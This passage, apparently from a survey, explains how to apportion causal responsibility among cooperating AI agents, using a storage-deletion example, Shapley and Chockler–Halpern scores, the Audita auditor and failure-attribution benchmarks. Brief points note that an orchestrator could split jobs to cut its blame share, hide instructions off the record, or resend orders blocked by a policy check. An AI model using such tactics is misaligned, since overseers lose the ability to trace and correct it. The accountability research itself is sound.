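N again controls how much the cost counts, and the group's score is the highest value over all the arrangements it could have made. If no two fishermen speak the same language, the cost of coordinating is so high that the group's score is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, the score is high. The score for the hundred orchestrators depends on whether they could check with one another. If a single message would have been enough, the group's score is close to 1, and each orchestrator gets about 1/100 because they are all alike.

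Friedenberg and Halpern require the members' scores to add up to the group's score (efficiency) and to stay the same when the agents are renamed (symmetry). They also require that if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, its score in the first is at least as high (strong monotonicity). Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez (2016) reached the same rule for lawsuits in which the damage each party does depends on what earlier parties did, and found that it fits some earlier court decisions well.

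In one example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven and fails because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the other six would vote yes with probability 0.6. She also believed that any n members could raise that probability by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that switching her own vote would cost another 2,000. Under these beliefs, the bill had a 0.544 chance of passing with her voting no, and would have had a 0.998 chance if all seven members had applied pressure. The difference is 0.453, and the discount for the cost of 700 reduces it to a group score of 0.390 (the published figures imply N = 5,000). Her own share of that score is 0.073.

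A colleague with the same beliefs, who could have switched her vote for only 500, gets 0.120, although the group's score is still 0.390. Another no voter thought social pressure was less effective. This lowers the group's score to 0.317 but raises her own share to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when the group can do less. Even a member who voted yes gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

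A group has no beliefs of its own, so whoever applies the measure has to choose between one member's beliefs and those society would think reasonable. Friedenberg and Halpern also allow each agent only one action and leave longer plans to future work, so their definition doesn't cover an orchestrator that gives an order, reads the reply and then gives another.

### Two cars at a junction

Mu and Najib's example of two self-driving cars at a snowy junction doesn't involve beliefs or costs. The first car stops with probability 0.8 if it brakes, and the second stops with probability 0.4 if it brakes. They crash unless at least one stops. Neither brakes, so they crash.

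To find v for a group, we keep its members doing what they did and let everyone outside the group do whatever makes the crash least likely:

- With both cars in the group, neither brakes and the crash is certain, so v = 1.
- With only the first car in the group, the second brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.6, so v = 0.6.
- With only the second car in the group, the first brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.2, so v = 0.2.
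- With neither in the group, both brake and both have to fail, so v = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The first car raises v by 0.48 (from 0.12 to 0.6) if it joins before the second car, and by 0.8 (from 0.2 to 1) if it joins after. Its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. The second car raises v by 0.08 if it joins before the first and by 0.4 if it joins after, so its degree is 0.24. The first car is more responsible because it had a better chance of stopping.

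The two degrees add up to 0.88 because the cars would have crashed 12% of the time even if both had braked. Mu and Najib call the avoidable 0.88 the attributable value. To split a repair bill, we would divide each degree by 0.88, which makes the first car's share 73% and the second's 27%. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, both degrees would be 0, and we could not split the bill this way.

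Mu and Najib prove that the degrees always add up to the attributable value (efficiency), that two agents get the same degree if they make the same difference to every group (symmetry), and that an agent gets 0 if it makes no difference to any group (null player). A helper that read its order correctly and left the records alone gets 0 under the null player property.

They assume that parties outside the group try to prevent the harm because, in hindsight, everyone would have preferred to avoid it. The assumption is really about what each party could have done, though it may seem strange for helpers that had no idea anything was wrong. We get the same shares by asking how much each group could have lowered the chance of a crash if everyone else had acted as they did. The first car could have lowered it by 0.8, the second by 0.4 and both together by 0.88, and the Shapley shares are again 0.64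 and 0.24. Apart from costs and beliefs, this is Friedenberg and Halpern's approach.

Dividing responsibility this way has an awkward consequence for bystanders. Suppose a monitoring agent could have halted the deletion and didn't. The calculation assumes that the monitor halts the deletion whenever it is outside the group, so the records are lost only if the group includes the orchestrator, the helper and the monitor, and each has a 1/3 share. If a hundred agents had permission to halt the deletion, the orchestrator, the helper and each of those agents would have a 1/102 share. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which parties were supposed to intervene. The ranking of normal worlds served this purpose in the example of the hundred doctors.

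### Shares in the storage example

We treat the orchestrator and each helper as parties. We assume that each could have prevented its own part in the loss, the orchestrator by not giving its orders and a helper by checking the folder.

When an orchestrator sends one command to ten helpers and any one helper's deletion is enough to lose the records, a group can cause the loss if it contains the orchestrator and at least one helper. If the eleven parties join in a random order, the orchestrator completes such a group unless it joins first, so its share is 10/11 of the loss, or $100,000. A helper completes the group only if the orchestrator joins first and the helper joins second. The probability of this is 1/11 × 1/10, so each helper's share is 1/110, or $1,000.

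With nine helpers and nine copies, the loss requires all ten parties, so only the last to join completes the group. Each party, including the orchestrator, has a 1/10 share, or $11,000.

| Version | Chockler–Halpern score of each command | Orchestrator's Shapley share | Each helper's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One helper | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One command to ten helpers, any one enough | 1 | 10/11 | 1/110 |
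| Ten separate commands, any one enough | 1/10 | 10/11 | 1/110 |
| One command to nine helpers, all needed | 1 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Sending ten separate commands doesn't change the orchestrator's Shapley share, because it is one party however many commands it sends. Its share does shrink when it adds necessary helpers, whereas its Chockler–Halpern score shrinks when it adds redundant commands. If there are n helpers and the loss requires k of their n deletions, the orchestrator's share is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). That is n/(n + 1) if any one deletion is enough, 1/(n + 1) if all are required, and 6/11 if five out of ten are required. So an orchestrator that pays a penalty in proportion to its Shapley share has a reason to split a job into 99 necessary steps and give each to a different helper, since it then bears only 1% of any loss.

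These numbers make some sense. With redundant helpers, no single helper could have saved the records by being careful, but the orchestrator could have saved them by withholding the order. With nine copies, any of the ten parties could have saved them. However, the rule ignores the fact that the orchestrator wrote the order that the nine helpers misread.

The shares also depend on who counts as a party. Suppose one vendor supplies all the helpers and must pay for their mistakes. If we count the vendor as a single party, the loss requires both the vendor and the orchestrator's owner, and each pays $55,000 in every version. If we count the helpers separately, the vendor's total falls to $10,000 with ten redundant helpers and rises to $99,000 with nine necessary ones. We could also count each of the ten separate commands as a party. There are then twenty parties in identical positions, so each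 has a share of 1/20, and the orchestrator's commands add up to only 1/2. For damages, it seems best to count one party per payer, because copies of a model don't pay damages separately. The orchestrator's owner then gains nothing if the orchestrator adds steps, provided the same vendor supplies the extra helpers.

The assumption that a careful helper never misreads an order is optimistic. Suppose there is one helper, which worked carelessly, and that it misreads 5% of its orders when careless and 1% when careful. Then v is 0.05 for both parties together, 0.01 for the orchestrator alone, and 0 otherwise. The orchestrator's degree is 0.03 and the helper's is 0.02. If taking care wouldn't have helped, the orchestrator's degree is 0.05 and the helper's is 0, so an orchestrator bears more of the responsibility when its helper couldn't have done better.

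### Better conduct, more blame

The calculations so far treat each party as making a single choice. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider agents that make many decisions over time. The total to divide is the gap between the best result the agents could have expected by acting together and the result they could expect from the way they behaved. The paper proves that no rule can do all of the following:

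- assign blame for exactly the whole gap;
- blame two agents equally if they make the same difference;
- assign no blame to an agent that makes no difference;
- never blame an agent more for changing its behavior in a way that improves the result, while the others carry on as before.

The Shapley value fails on the last point. Suppose that delegating the clean-up is worth 10 if the helper is careful and 0 if it is careless, and that the orchestrator can do the job itself, slowly, for a value of 4. Suppose also that the helper is careless. If the orchestrator delegates, the gap is 10. The orchestrator could have gained 4 by acting differently on its own, and the helper could have gained 10. Together they could also have gained 10. The orchestrator's Shapley share is therefore (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and the helper's is 8. If the orchestrator does the job itself, the gap falls to 6. Neither could have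 improved the result alone, but together they could have gained 6, so each has a share of 3. The orchestrator's blame therefore rises from 2 to 3 when it chooses the better option.

Triantafyllou and colleagues show the same fault in a simulation where two agents steer one figure across a grid with dangerous squares. The second agent can override the first but incurs a penalty for doing so, and it uses a model of the first agent's behavior to decide when to override. A rule that rewards good conduct should assign the second agent the least blame when its model is accurate, but the Shapley value doesn't do this.

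An alternative is to blame each agent for how much better the result could have been if it alone had acted differently, which the paper calls marginal contribution. Under this rule, an agent never gets more blame for behaving better. In the example above, the orchestrator's blame is 4 if it delegates and 0 if it does the job itself. But the rule can assign far too much blame or too little. In another simulation, four agents failed to meet a condition at every step. When any one of them could have met it alone, each was blamed for the whole failure, and when it took two, none was blamed. Similarly, two orchestrators that independently order the same deletion would get no blame, because neither could have prevented it alone.

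The paper proposes a compromise called average participation. For every group of agents, the rule takes what the group could have gained, divides it equally among the members who matter, and then averages over all the groups. It never assigns more blame than the gap, and it meets a weaker version of the requirement about better conduct. The three rules give the following results in the storage example, with the loss counted as 1.

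| Rule | Ten helpers, any one enough: orchestrator | Each helper | Total | Nine helpers, all needed: each party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.91 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Average participation | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

With ten redundant helpers, average participation leaves half the loss unassigned and gives the orchestrator only about twice as much blame as each helper, although the orchestrator alone could have saved the records. Few auditors would accept that result. Marginal contribution gives the most sensible result for the orchestrator in this version, but only because a single party was in control.

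All three rules require the auditor to know how each agent tends to behave. For cases where she can only estimate this, Triantafyllou and colleagues add a requirement that her uncertainty must never increase an agent's blame. They name it after the jurist William Blackstone, who said that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their tests, applying the Shapley value to a best estimate of the agents' behavior typically gave an agent too much blame. A cautious version, which takes the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, never did, but it assigned less blame as the uncertainty grew.

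### Helpers that react to an earlier order

An orchestrator may do nothing except start its helpers. Whether that makes it a cause of the loss depends on how the helpers would have reacted if it had acted differently, and Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition handles such reactions badly.

In their example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a man's water or his wine, and an assassin sees which one he chooses and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the man dies. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because if we hold fixed that the wine is poisoned, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved him. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the man would have died whatever the bodyguard chose. Adding normality doesn't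 solve the problem, because the natural ranking treats the antidote and the poison ending up in the same drink as abnormal, and the death then has no cause.

Their own definition starts from a smallest set of acts that passes the but-for test when we change all of them together. An act in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the changed world as it had when it acted. Otherwise, the act is only part of the contingency. In this case, the smallest set is the poisoning alone, so the assassin's act is the only cause.

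Under the definition, an orchestrator can influence what a helper does without causing the resulting harm. Suppose an orchestrator can lock only one of two folders of records, and a sabotaged helper wipes whichever folder is open. The company loses records either way, so the orchestrator's choice of folder isn't a cause of the loss. In the ordinary storage example, the helper would have deleted nothing without the order, so the order is still a cause with degree 1.

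Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 250 card games that a team of two agents failed to win, to see how often this matters. In games with 12 actions by the team, the modified definition usually counted at least two actions as parts of causes when the players would have had different information in the changed world. It also usually produced at least four cases like the bodyguard's, where a smaller set of changes would have been enough. When these errors were corrected, the maximum total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. The m/k formula for team plans, by Alechina, Halpern and Logan, was the most sensitive to the errors about information, but removing cases like the bodyguard's changed its results in only one of the 250 games. The researchers found the causes by exhaustive search, which limits the method to small games. *Towards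 Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces this with a tree search guided by sampling.

The m/k formula gives an orchestrator full responsibility for the loss in all four versions of the storage example, so adding necessary helpers lowers its Shapley share but not its m/k score. But the formula counts actions, while the Shapley value counts parties. The two unwilling road contractors, one with two jobs and the other with one, scored 2/3 and 1/3 under the formula, but their Shapley shares are 1/2 each because the road stays unfinished unless both change their minds. The m/k result seems fairer if the contractor with two jobs refused each one separately, and the Shapley result seems fairer if each contractor refused once.

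*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of an act's effect runs through other agents' reactions. Suppose an AI system recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The patient does badly, but would have done well if the system had recommended E. E may be the better treatment, or it may be so plainly wrong that the clinician would have replaced it with a good one. The researchers think it is misleading to judge the AI without separating these possibilities.

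To isolate the part of the effect that ran through the clinician, they work out what the clinician would have done if the AI had recommended E. They then insert those decisions into the actual case, where the AI recommended C, and keep the AI's later actions as they were. Any improvement in the patient's outcome is the clinician's part of the effect. They tested this in a simulation with eight treatments and up to 20 rounds, and looked for alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even with the clinician's trust in the AI set fairly high (0.6), close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician.

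Estimating such effects from records requires an assumption about how chance influences decisions, because two causal models can fit the same data but lead to different conclusions about what would have happened otherwise. In a second test environment, where the researchers knew the true model, a wrong assumption could make the estimates much less accurate.

For an orchestrator that delegates everything, the whole effect of an order runs through its helpers. In the storage example with one helper, if the orchestrator still gives the order but the helper acts as it would have without one, the helper does nothing and the records survive. Subtracting the effect that runs through helpers from the orchestrator's responsibility would be a mistake, because an agent could then escape all responsibility by never acting itself. The researchers instead suggest that methods for attributing responsibility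 should take account of causes whose effects run through other agents. The measure also can't distinguish a helper that misread its order from one that carried out a destructive order exactly, since in both cases the whole effect runs through the helper.

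## Running the calculation on records of AI systems

So far, we have written the few variables and equations for each calculation ourselves. An orchestrator that works overnight may exchange thousands of messages with its helpers, and an auditor has to build the model from the log. The audit can fail because the search for causes takes too long, or because the log lacks information required for the equations.

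### The cost of the search

Under the original definition, an auditor shows that an event is a cause by finding a contingency that satisfies AC2. Chockler and Halpern cite Eiter and Lukasiewicz's proofs of how hard this is. If every variable has two values, the problem is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed contingency quickly, but the time every known method takes to find one can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If variables can have more than two values, the problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder. Even checking a proposed contingency can then take a long search, because AC2(b) has to hold whichever variables on the path we return to their actual values.

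Finding the degree of responsibility takes only a little more work. A model with n variables has only about n possible degrees (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), so a program can repeatedly check whether the degree is at least 1/k, halving the range each time. With 1,000 variables, it needs about ten checks, each roughly as hard as deciding whether the event is a cause. Finding the degree of blame requires repeating this calculation for every situation the agent thinks possible. If each of ten helpers may misread an order, there are 1,024 situations. We avoided listing them earlier only because the helpers were all alike.

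The modified definition allows the auditor to hold other variables only at their actual values, so she can check whether a proposed change prevents the outcome by recomputing the equations once. But trying every change quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. She can change a two-valued variable, hold it, or let it follow its equation, which makes 3ⁿ combinations for n variables. That is about 59,000 for ten variables and 3.5 billion for twenty. She also has to confirm that no smaller combination would have been enough.

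Du and Chen use the modified definition in Audita, and they prove that the auditor never needs to hold anything fixed if cancelling a message can't help bring about the harm. That is true of all four versions of the storage example, because their equations use only "and" and "or". The auditor then only has to choose which messages to cancel, about a million combinations for twenty messages. She can also ignore any message with no chain of instructions leading to the harm, so a log with 10,000 entries may leave only ten to test.

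In the simulated factory, one query took 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting messages, 15 seconds with 12, and 62 seconds with 14. The time roughly doubles with each extra message, so 20 messages would take about an hour and 30 would take about 47 days. The version with ten separate commands has 20 messages, because each command leads to a deletion request. Replacing the ten commands with one plan variable leaves 11 candidates, which would take about 8 seconds. An hour per query is practical for an engineer investigating a lost database, but not for a training scheme that scores millions of actions.

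### What the record must hold

To build the model, the auditor needs to know what each agent did, who instructed it to do so, and what someone was required to do but didn't. Ordinary logs record only the first of these reasonably well.

Suppose the log contains the helper's deletion but not the orchestrator's order, as in the broken chain of delegation that Nian and colleagues describe. The model then has no variable for the order, so the order can't be a cause. The helper's deletion gets a degree of responsibility of 1, and nothing in the result shows that anything is missing.

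Their own tool, Aegis, only partly solves this. It intercepts each tool call before it runs and stores a signed record of the tool, its full arguments, its output and the policy decision. It supports 14 agent frameworks and adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so it can record actions in detail with little slowdown. But Aegis records the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation above it. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how to capture that chain without making every framework use the same event format.

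Logs also tend to omit failed attempts. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it. Such a log also wouldn't show whether an orchestrator rephrased and resent a blocked order, which changed the orchestrator's degree of responsibility under some of the formulas above.

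Failures to act are the hardest to record. If the log contains no approval for a deletion, either nobody approved it or nobody logged the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems might need to mark when each phase of a task begins and ends, but they leave the problem open. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never stores, adding more entries cannot settle whether an agent broke it.

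Nian and colleagues report a method that could help an auditor fill in part of an incomplete record afterwards. It hides a statistical signal in the text that each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the tokens (fragments of words) to the right agent. The method recovers who wrote each passage and the order of the passages in the final text, but not who gave instructions to whom, which the equations need.

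Du and Chen instead make agents supply the links as they work. Every message in their system contains its author, its content, the earlier messages the author is acting on, its intended effect, and a digital signature. When a helper's deletion request cites the orchestrator's order, the helper attests that it made the request because of the order. The recorder seals the messages in batches with cryptographic fingerprints, so later changes or deletions are detectable. To account for omissions, the operator registers each agent's duties, and the system adds a variable for every required message that an agent didn't send.

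The extra storage was modest in tests, at 393 bytes per message and 118 kilobytes per incident. Getting every vendor's agents to cite their instructions is probably a bigger obstacle.

### From messages to a verdict

Suppose the orchestrator sends ten separate commands and the storage service handles the ten requests one at a time, so that helper 1 deletes the folder and the other nine get an error. The company has registered three rules:

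- The orchestrator must get approval before it orders a deletion.
- A helper must list a folder's contents before it deletes the folder.
- A monitoring agent must suspend all deletions if a request touches customer records.

The orchestrator got approval, no helper listed the folder's contents, and the monitoring agent did nothing.

Audita first checks whether each message had its intended effect and whether that effect contributed to the harm. The nine late requests had no effect, so it removes them and the commands that led to them before computing degrees of responsibility. Without those requests, nothing needs to be held fixed, so the modified formula gives the command to helper 1 a degree of 1 instead of the earlier 1/10. The monitoring agent's failure to halt the deletion also has degree 1.

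Next, Audita confirms each cause by rerunning the incident without it, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin. The rerun must also leave out the nine late requests. Otherwise helper 2's request would delete the folder, and the real cause would fail the check. Du and Chen say they rerun only the part of the record that leads to the harm, which should exclude the late requests. However, in their test of preemption, a halt had already stopped the preempted command, so they didn't test a case where a backup would have taken over.

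The rerun reproduces the incident exactly only if the operator has fixed the model's weights, random seeds and tool versions, and runs one replay at a time, because processing several at once changes how the numbers round. If a company rents its model from a provider, Audita reruns the incident many times and compares how often the harm occurs with and without the suspected cause. The number of reruns needed is a serious limitation for rare accidents. Suppose the helper misreads 5% of its orders, so the loss occurs in 5% of reruns with the order and in none without it. By Du and Chen's formula, at 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 3,500 reruns of each version for a difference that small to count, even with the margin set to zero. With fewer, Audita wouldn't report the order as a cause. Du and Chen designed it to err toward missing causes rather than making false accusations.

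Finally, Audita reports whether each party broke a rule separately from whether it caused the harm:

| Party | Broke a registered rule? | Degree of responsibility for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | No | 1 |
| Helper 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Helpers 2 to 10 | Yes | 0 |
| Monitoring agent | Yes | 1 |

Du and Chen count a party as culpable only if it broke a rule and has a degree above 0, so here helper 1 and the monitoring agent are culpable. Helpers 2 to 10 were just as careless as helper 1, so the report lists their breach, but they are not culpable for the loss. A verdict that named only one culprit would omit their breach. If the company had also required the orchestrator to name the exact folder, the orchestrator would be culpable too, though no degree in the table would change.

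Everybody in a chain of delegation may have degree 1, since the harm depends on every link. Audita therefore marks an agent as a conduit if it only passed on what it received. If a coordinating agent forwards the orchestrator's order word for word to the helper, its message has degree 1, but the agent is a conduit. A helper that carries out an explicit order to delete the customer records would also be a conduit, but one that misreads a harmless order would not. Du and Chen call their test "clean-input replay". They don't explain how it works, but it presumably means rerunning the agent on a correct instruction to see whether the error disappears. Being a conduit doesn't excuse an agent that had a duty to check. A helper required to list the folder's contents is still in breach if it obeys a destructive order without looking.

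When messages are missing from the record, the degree of responsibility becomes a range. Suppose the service runs all ten requests as one batch, so that each command has degree 1/10, and someone later removes one command from the record. The sealed fingerprint shows that a message is missing but not what it contained. If the missing command also led to a deletion, the others have degree 1/10; if it didn't, they have degree 1/9. Audita names the author of the missing message and reports both ends of the range, so the auditor can see how much the missing evidence matters. If nine of the ten commands are missing, the range for the remaining one is 1/10 to 1.

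Du and Chen acknowledge that insiders can make a party that followed every rule a genuine cause of harm. They reply that Audita never finds such a party culpable and can issue a certificate identifying whoever arranged for it to cause the harm.

They also prove a limit on any auditor who works only from the record. A rule that never finds a careful agent in breach must also clear a careful agent that makes an honest mistake. Catching every harmful mistake would require identifying wrong answers without being given the right ones, which is as hard as solving the original task. A helper that listed the folder's contents and still mistook customer records for old files would therefore have degree 1 and no breach. An auditor who finds this unacceptable has to write a stricter duty, and deciding how strict is the same problem as choosing a standard of care.

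### How well Audita did in tests

Du and Chen ran two kinds of test. In one, language-model agents solved grade-school math problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers by a declared rule, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen injected faults and generated three sets of 480 cases, one for development and two for testing.

The other test, CulpaBench, simulates robots in a factory, with incidents whose causes are known in advance. These include one with two commands that are each enough to cause an accident, one with a missing halt, and one with a chain of delegation.

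They measured responsibility error, the distance between the degrees a method reports and the true ones, so 0 is perfect.

| Method | Error on math problems | Average error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Change one event at a time and rerun | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
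| Audita with duties, given the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita with duties, not given the correct answers | 0.159 | not reported |

On the math problems, Audita did no better without the duties than changing one event at a time, so the duties account for all of its advantage. But Du and Chen's "true" degrees also take account of duties, so a method that uses them was bound to do better than one that doesn't. The results show that Audita calculates responsibility as Du and Chen define it, but not that an independent panel would agree with the definition.

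Audita did slightly better without the correct answers, because the version that has them counts a solver's honest mistake as a breach and the true degrees don't. The difference is small compared with the variation across the three sets of cases. Audita's advantage over the Shapley value reversed when a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran the agents. Audita then had an error of 0.111, and the Shapley value had 0.041.

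Du and Chen expected joint causes to be rare because they had injected single faults, but they report that 95–98% of the harmful incidents had joint causes. Their counts for the three sets are 56 out of 57, 43 out of 47, and 39 out of 41, and the second is only 91%. The causes were joint in all of these incidents because a solver's wrong answer would have done no harm if the aggregator had followed its rule. That partly reflects the design of the system, in which the aggregator's job was to catch such errors. Still, many real systems include an agent with a similar job, and a method that names only the solver will miss that agent's part in the harm.

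In a separate test, the causal facts of each case stayed the same and only the standard of duty changed. This changed who was culpable in 69.8% of cases. A report that an agent was culpable is therefore of little use unless it also states the rules the auditor applied.

The comparison with language-model judges is more informative than the perfect score on CulpaBench, because the same definitions produced both the answers and the answer key, although Du and Chen wrote the two programs separately. In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita blamed nobody, while the judges named an agent every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Du and Chen based the simulated incidents on 42 public records of robot accidents, none of which involved two events that were each enough to cause the harm. Such cases may be common among software agents that receive the same order, but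 there is little evidence for that so far.

All of Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- The operator can rerun the system exactly.
- All influence between agents passes through the recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

Du and Chen tested the second by moving 31% of the coordination between agents off the record. This hid 0.157 of the responsibility, but Audita never assigned anyone too much blame. In the storage example, an orchestrator would escape responsibility in the same way if it left instructions in a shared file and the helpers read the file without citing it.

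The evidence comes from one preprint with small groups of agents, injected faults and simulated robots. Du and Chen haven't tested Audita on physical robots or systems in commercial use. Audita handles only harms that begin at a definite moment, so it wouldn't apply to a helper that slowly corrupts the records over months.

### Benchmarks that name one culprit

Most research on diagnosing failures in groups of agents looks for a single answer. The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks, each labeled with one agent and one step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 of the logs come from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-built one, and that experts agreed on the labels through several rounds of discussion.

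According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the benchmark counts a step as a decisive error if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several such steps, the earliest gets the label.

The benchmark applies the but-for test and, when several errors are decisive, labels the earliest. In the storage example with one helper, withholding or clarifying the order would have saved the records, and so would correcting the helper's misreading. The order and the misreading are both decisive errors, so the label goes to the orchestrator, which acted first. With ten separate commands, correcting one saves nothing if the other nine still go out, so no step is decisive and the benchmark has no correct answer.

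Even on these terms, the task is hard for language models. Du and Chen cite the benchmark's own best results as 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step. Agent accuracy is a looser measure, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, because a method can name the right agent but the wrong one of its steps. When Du and Chen repeated the test with a different model, it named the right agent in 41–51% of cases, depending on the prompting method, and the right step in 26–34%, about twice the published 14.2%.

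Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. According to Du and Chen, in 58.7% of the logs an agent assigned to check or direct the others did nothing while the decisive error occurred, and the label named a different agent. A method that blamed the inactive agent would be scored as wrong, even though that agent could be a joint cause.

Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, removes the need to guess afterwards which step was decisive. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. The benchmark's designers inject one error into a successful run and keep the run only if it then fails, so they know which error turned success into failure. But the method still labels only one error per run as the cause. A verifier that could have caught the injected error gets no label, and a run that would have failed anyway for another reason never enters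 the benchmark. *BLADE* (2026), which tests several methods on parts of Who&When Pro, also had to remove data that would have revealed where the injected errors were.

Aegis-Bench, from 2025, comes closer to providing the data needed to grade responsibility. According to *Who Broke the System?* (2026), it has 9,533 failed runs with 24,843 injected errors, an average of 2.6 per run, so more than one agent can be at fault. But the number of errors isn't enough to grade them, because it would be the same whether two errors were both needed for the failure or each was enough to cause it.

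Audita's advantage disappears on Who&When itself. The benchmark's logs are fixed text that nobody can rerun, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita that only reads the log. It named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below two of the three ways of prompting a language-model judge and about ten points below the third. It named the right step in 32.1% of cases, better than two of the three. An auditor who wants degrees of responsibility therefore needs a system she can rerun, and the company has to arrange that before an accident.

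## How the scores compare with people's judgments of blame

Du and Chen's tests of Audita did not show whether other people would accept their definition of responsibility. Psychologists have compared some of the formal scores with ordinary people's judgments. This comparison matters if a score is to replace the opinion of a judge or jury. Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that decisions on legal causation often rest on common sense. A score that departs from common sense therefore needs a justification, perhaps an argument that people are making a mistake the formula avoids.

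### Team games

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had people play a game with three computer players. Everyone counted the triangles in a complicated diagram, and after each round the participants rated how responsible each player was for the team's win or loss. Each participant played under one of three rules for winning: the four players' errors could add up to at most 6, at least one player had to be within 2 of the right number, or no player could make any error.

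In an example that Gerstenberg and Lagnado use, John counts the triangles correctly, Kathy is off by 1, Tom by 2 and Mark by 3. We applied the Chockler–Halpern formula to this example under three rules for winning. If the errors may add up to 6, the team just wins. All four players have degree of responsibility 1, because the team would have lost if any one of them had been off by one more. If one good count is enough, the team wins, John, Kathy and Tom each have degree 1/3, and Mark has 0. If no errors are allowed, the team loses, Kathy, Tom and Mark each have 1/3, and John has 0.

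People's ratings also changed with the rule, and the Chockler–Halpern formula predicted them better than the other models Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested, including a simple counterfactual model. This is good evidence that people consider how close an act came to being decisive, but weaker evidence for the formula's exact values, since the best of several models may still not match the ratings closely.

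Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, studied teams in which some members were complements, meaning that both had to succeed, and others were substitutes, meaning that one success was enough. Across three experiments, people blamed a member more for the team's loss if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had.

The formula gives the same ordering. Suppose the customer records survive a bad deletion command only if a gatekeeper agent and at least one of two scanners work, and the first scanner fails. If the gatekeeper works and the second scanner fails, the first scanner's failure is decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the gatekeeper fails and the second scanner works, that degree is 1/3 under the original formula and 0 under the modified one.

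But Zultan and colleagues also found that people are sensitive to the number of ways in which a member could have been decisive, which the formula ignores. If the gatekeeper and both scanners fail, each failure has degree 1/2, because one change makes it decisive. The gatekeeper's failure would have been decisive if either scanner had worked, or both. A scanner's failure would have been decisive only if the gatekeeper had worked and the other scanner hadn't. People would probably blame the gatekeeper more. Triantafyllou and colleagues tried weighted averages over all contingencies, which seem closer to this way of thinking than a single count of changes.

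People's judgments also depend on their expectations. *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) proposed a model based on pivotality (whether an agent made a difference) and criticality (how important the agent seemed before anyone acted). The model explained the earlier results, and a new experiment that varied both factors supported it. *Attributing responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2014) likewise concludes that responsibility depends on how critical a contribution seemed and how close it came to making a difference.

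The formula 1/(k + 1) covers only pivotality, and in the storage example criticality gives the opposite ranking. When any one of ten deletions is enough to lose the records, all ten helpers have to be careful, so each is critical beforehand. But after all ten have deleted the folder, each deletion has degree 1/10 under the modified formula. With nine copies, a single careful helper would save the records, so no helper is critical beforehand, although each deletion has degree 1 afterwards. Someone who weighed both pivotality and criticality would presumably judge the two groups of helpers more alike than their degrees under the formula.

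*The dice are cast* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev, 2010) used a dice game to separate what players tried to contribute from what they did contribute. Three computer players each chose one of three dice, which differed in price and in their odds, and the team won if the rolls added up to more than a threshold. Participants' ratings depended on both the choice of die and the number rolled, but more participants relied on the choice. Choosing a die is a little like choosing between a cheap, careless helper and an expensive, careful one. The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on that choice, but the degree of blame and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness do. People seem to combine the choice and the outcome in one rating, while the formal approach scores them separately.

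### When one agent instructs another

No agent in these games gave orders to another. When harm requires both one agent's order and another agent's act of carrying it out, the order and the act each have degree of responsibility 1. Carro and Lagnado tested chains of this kind in five studies with participants from the UK and the US. All participants read about a hack that cost a bank and its customers millions of dollars. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the loss. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

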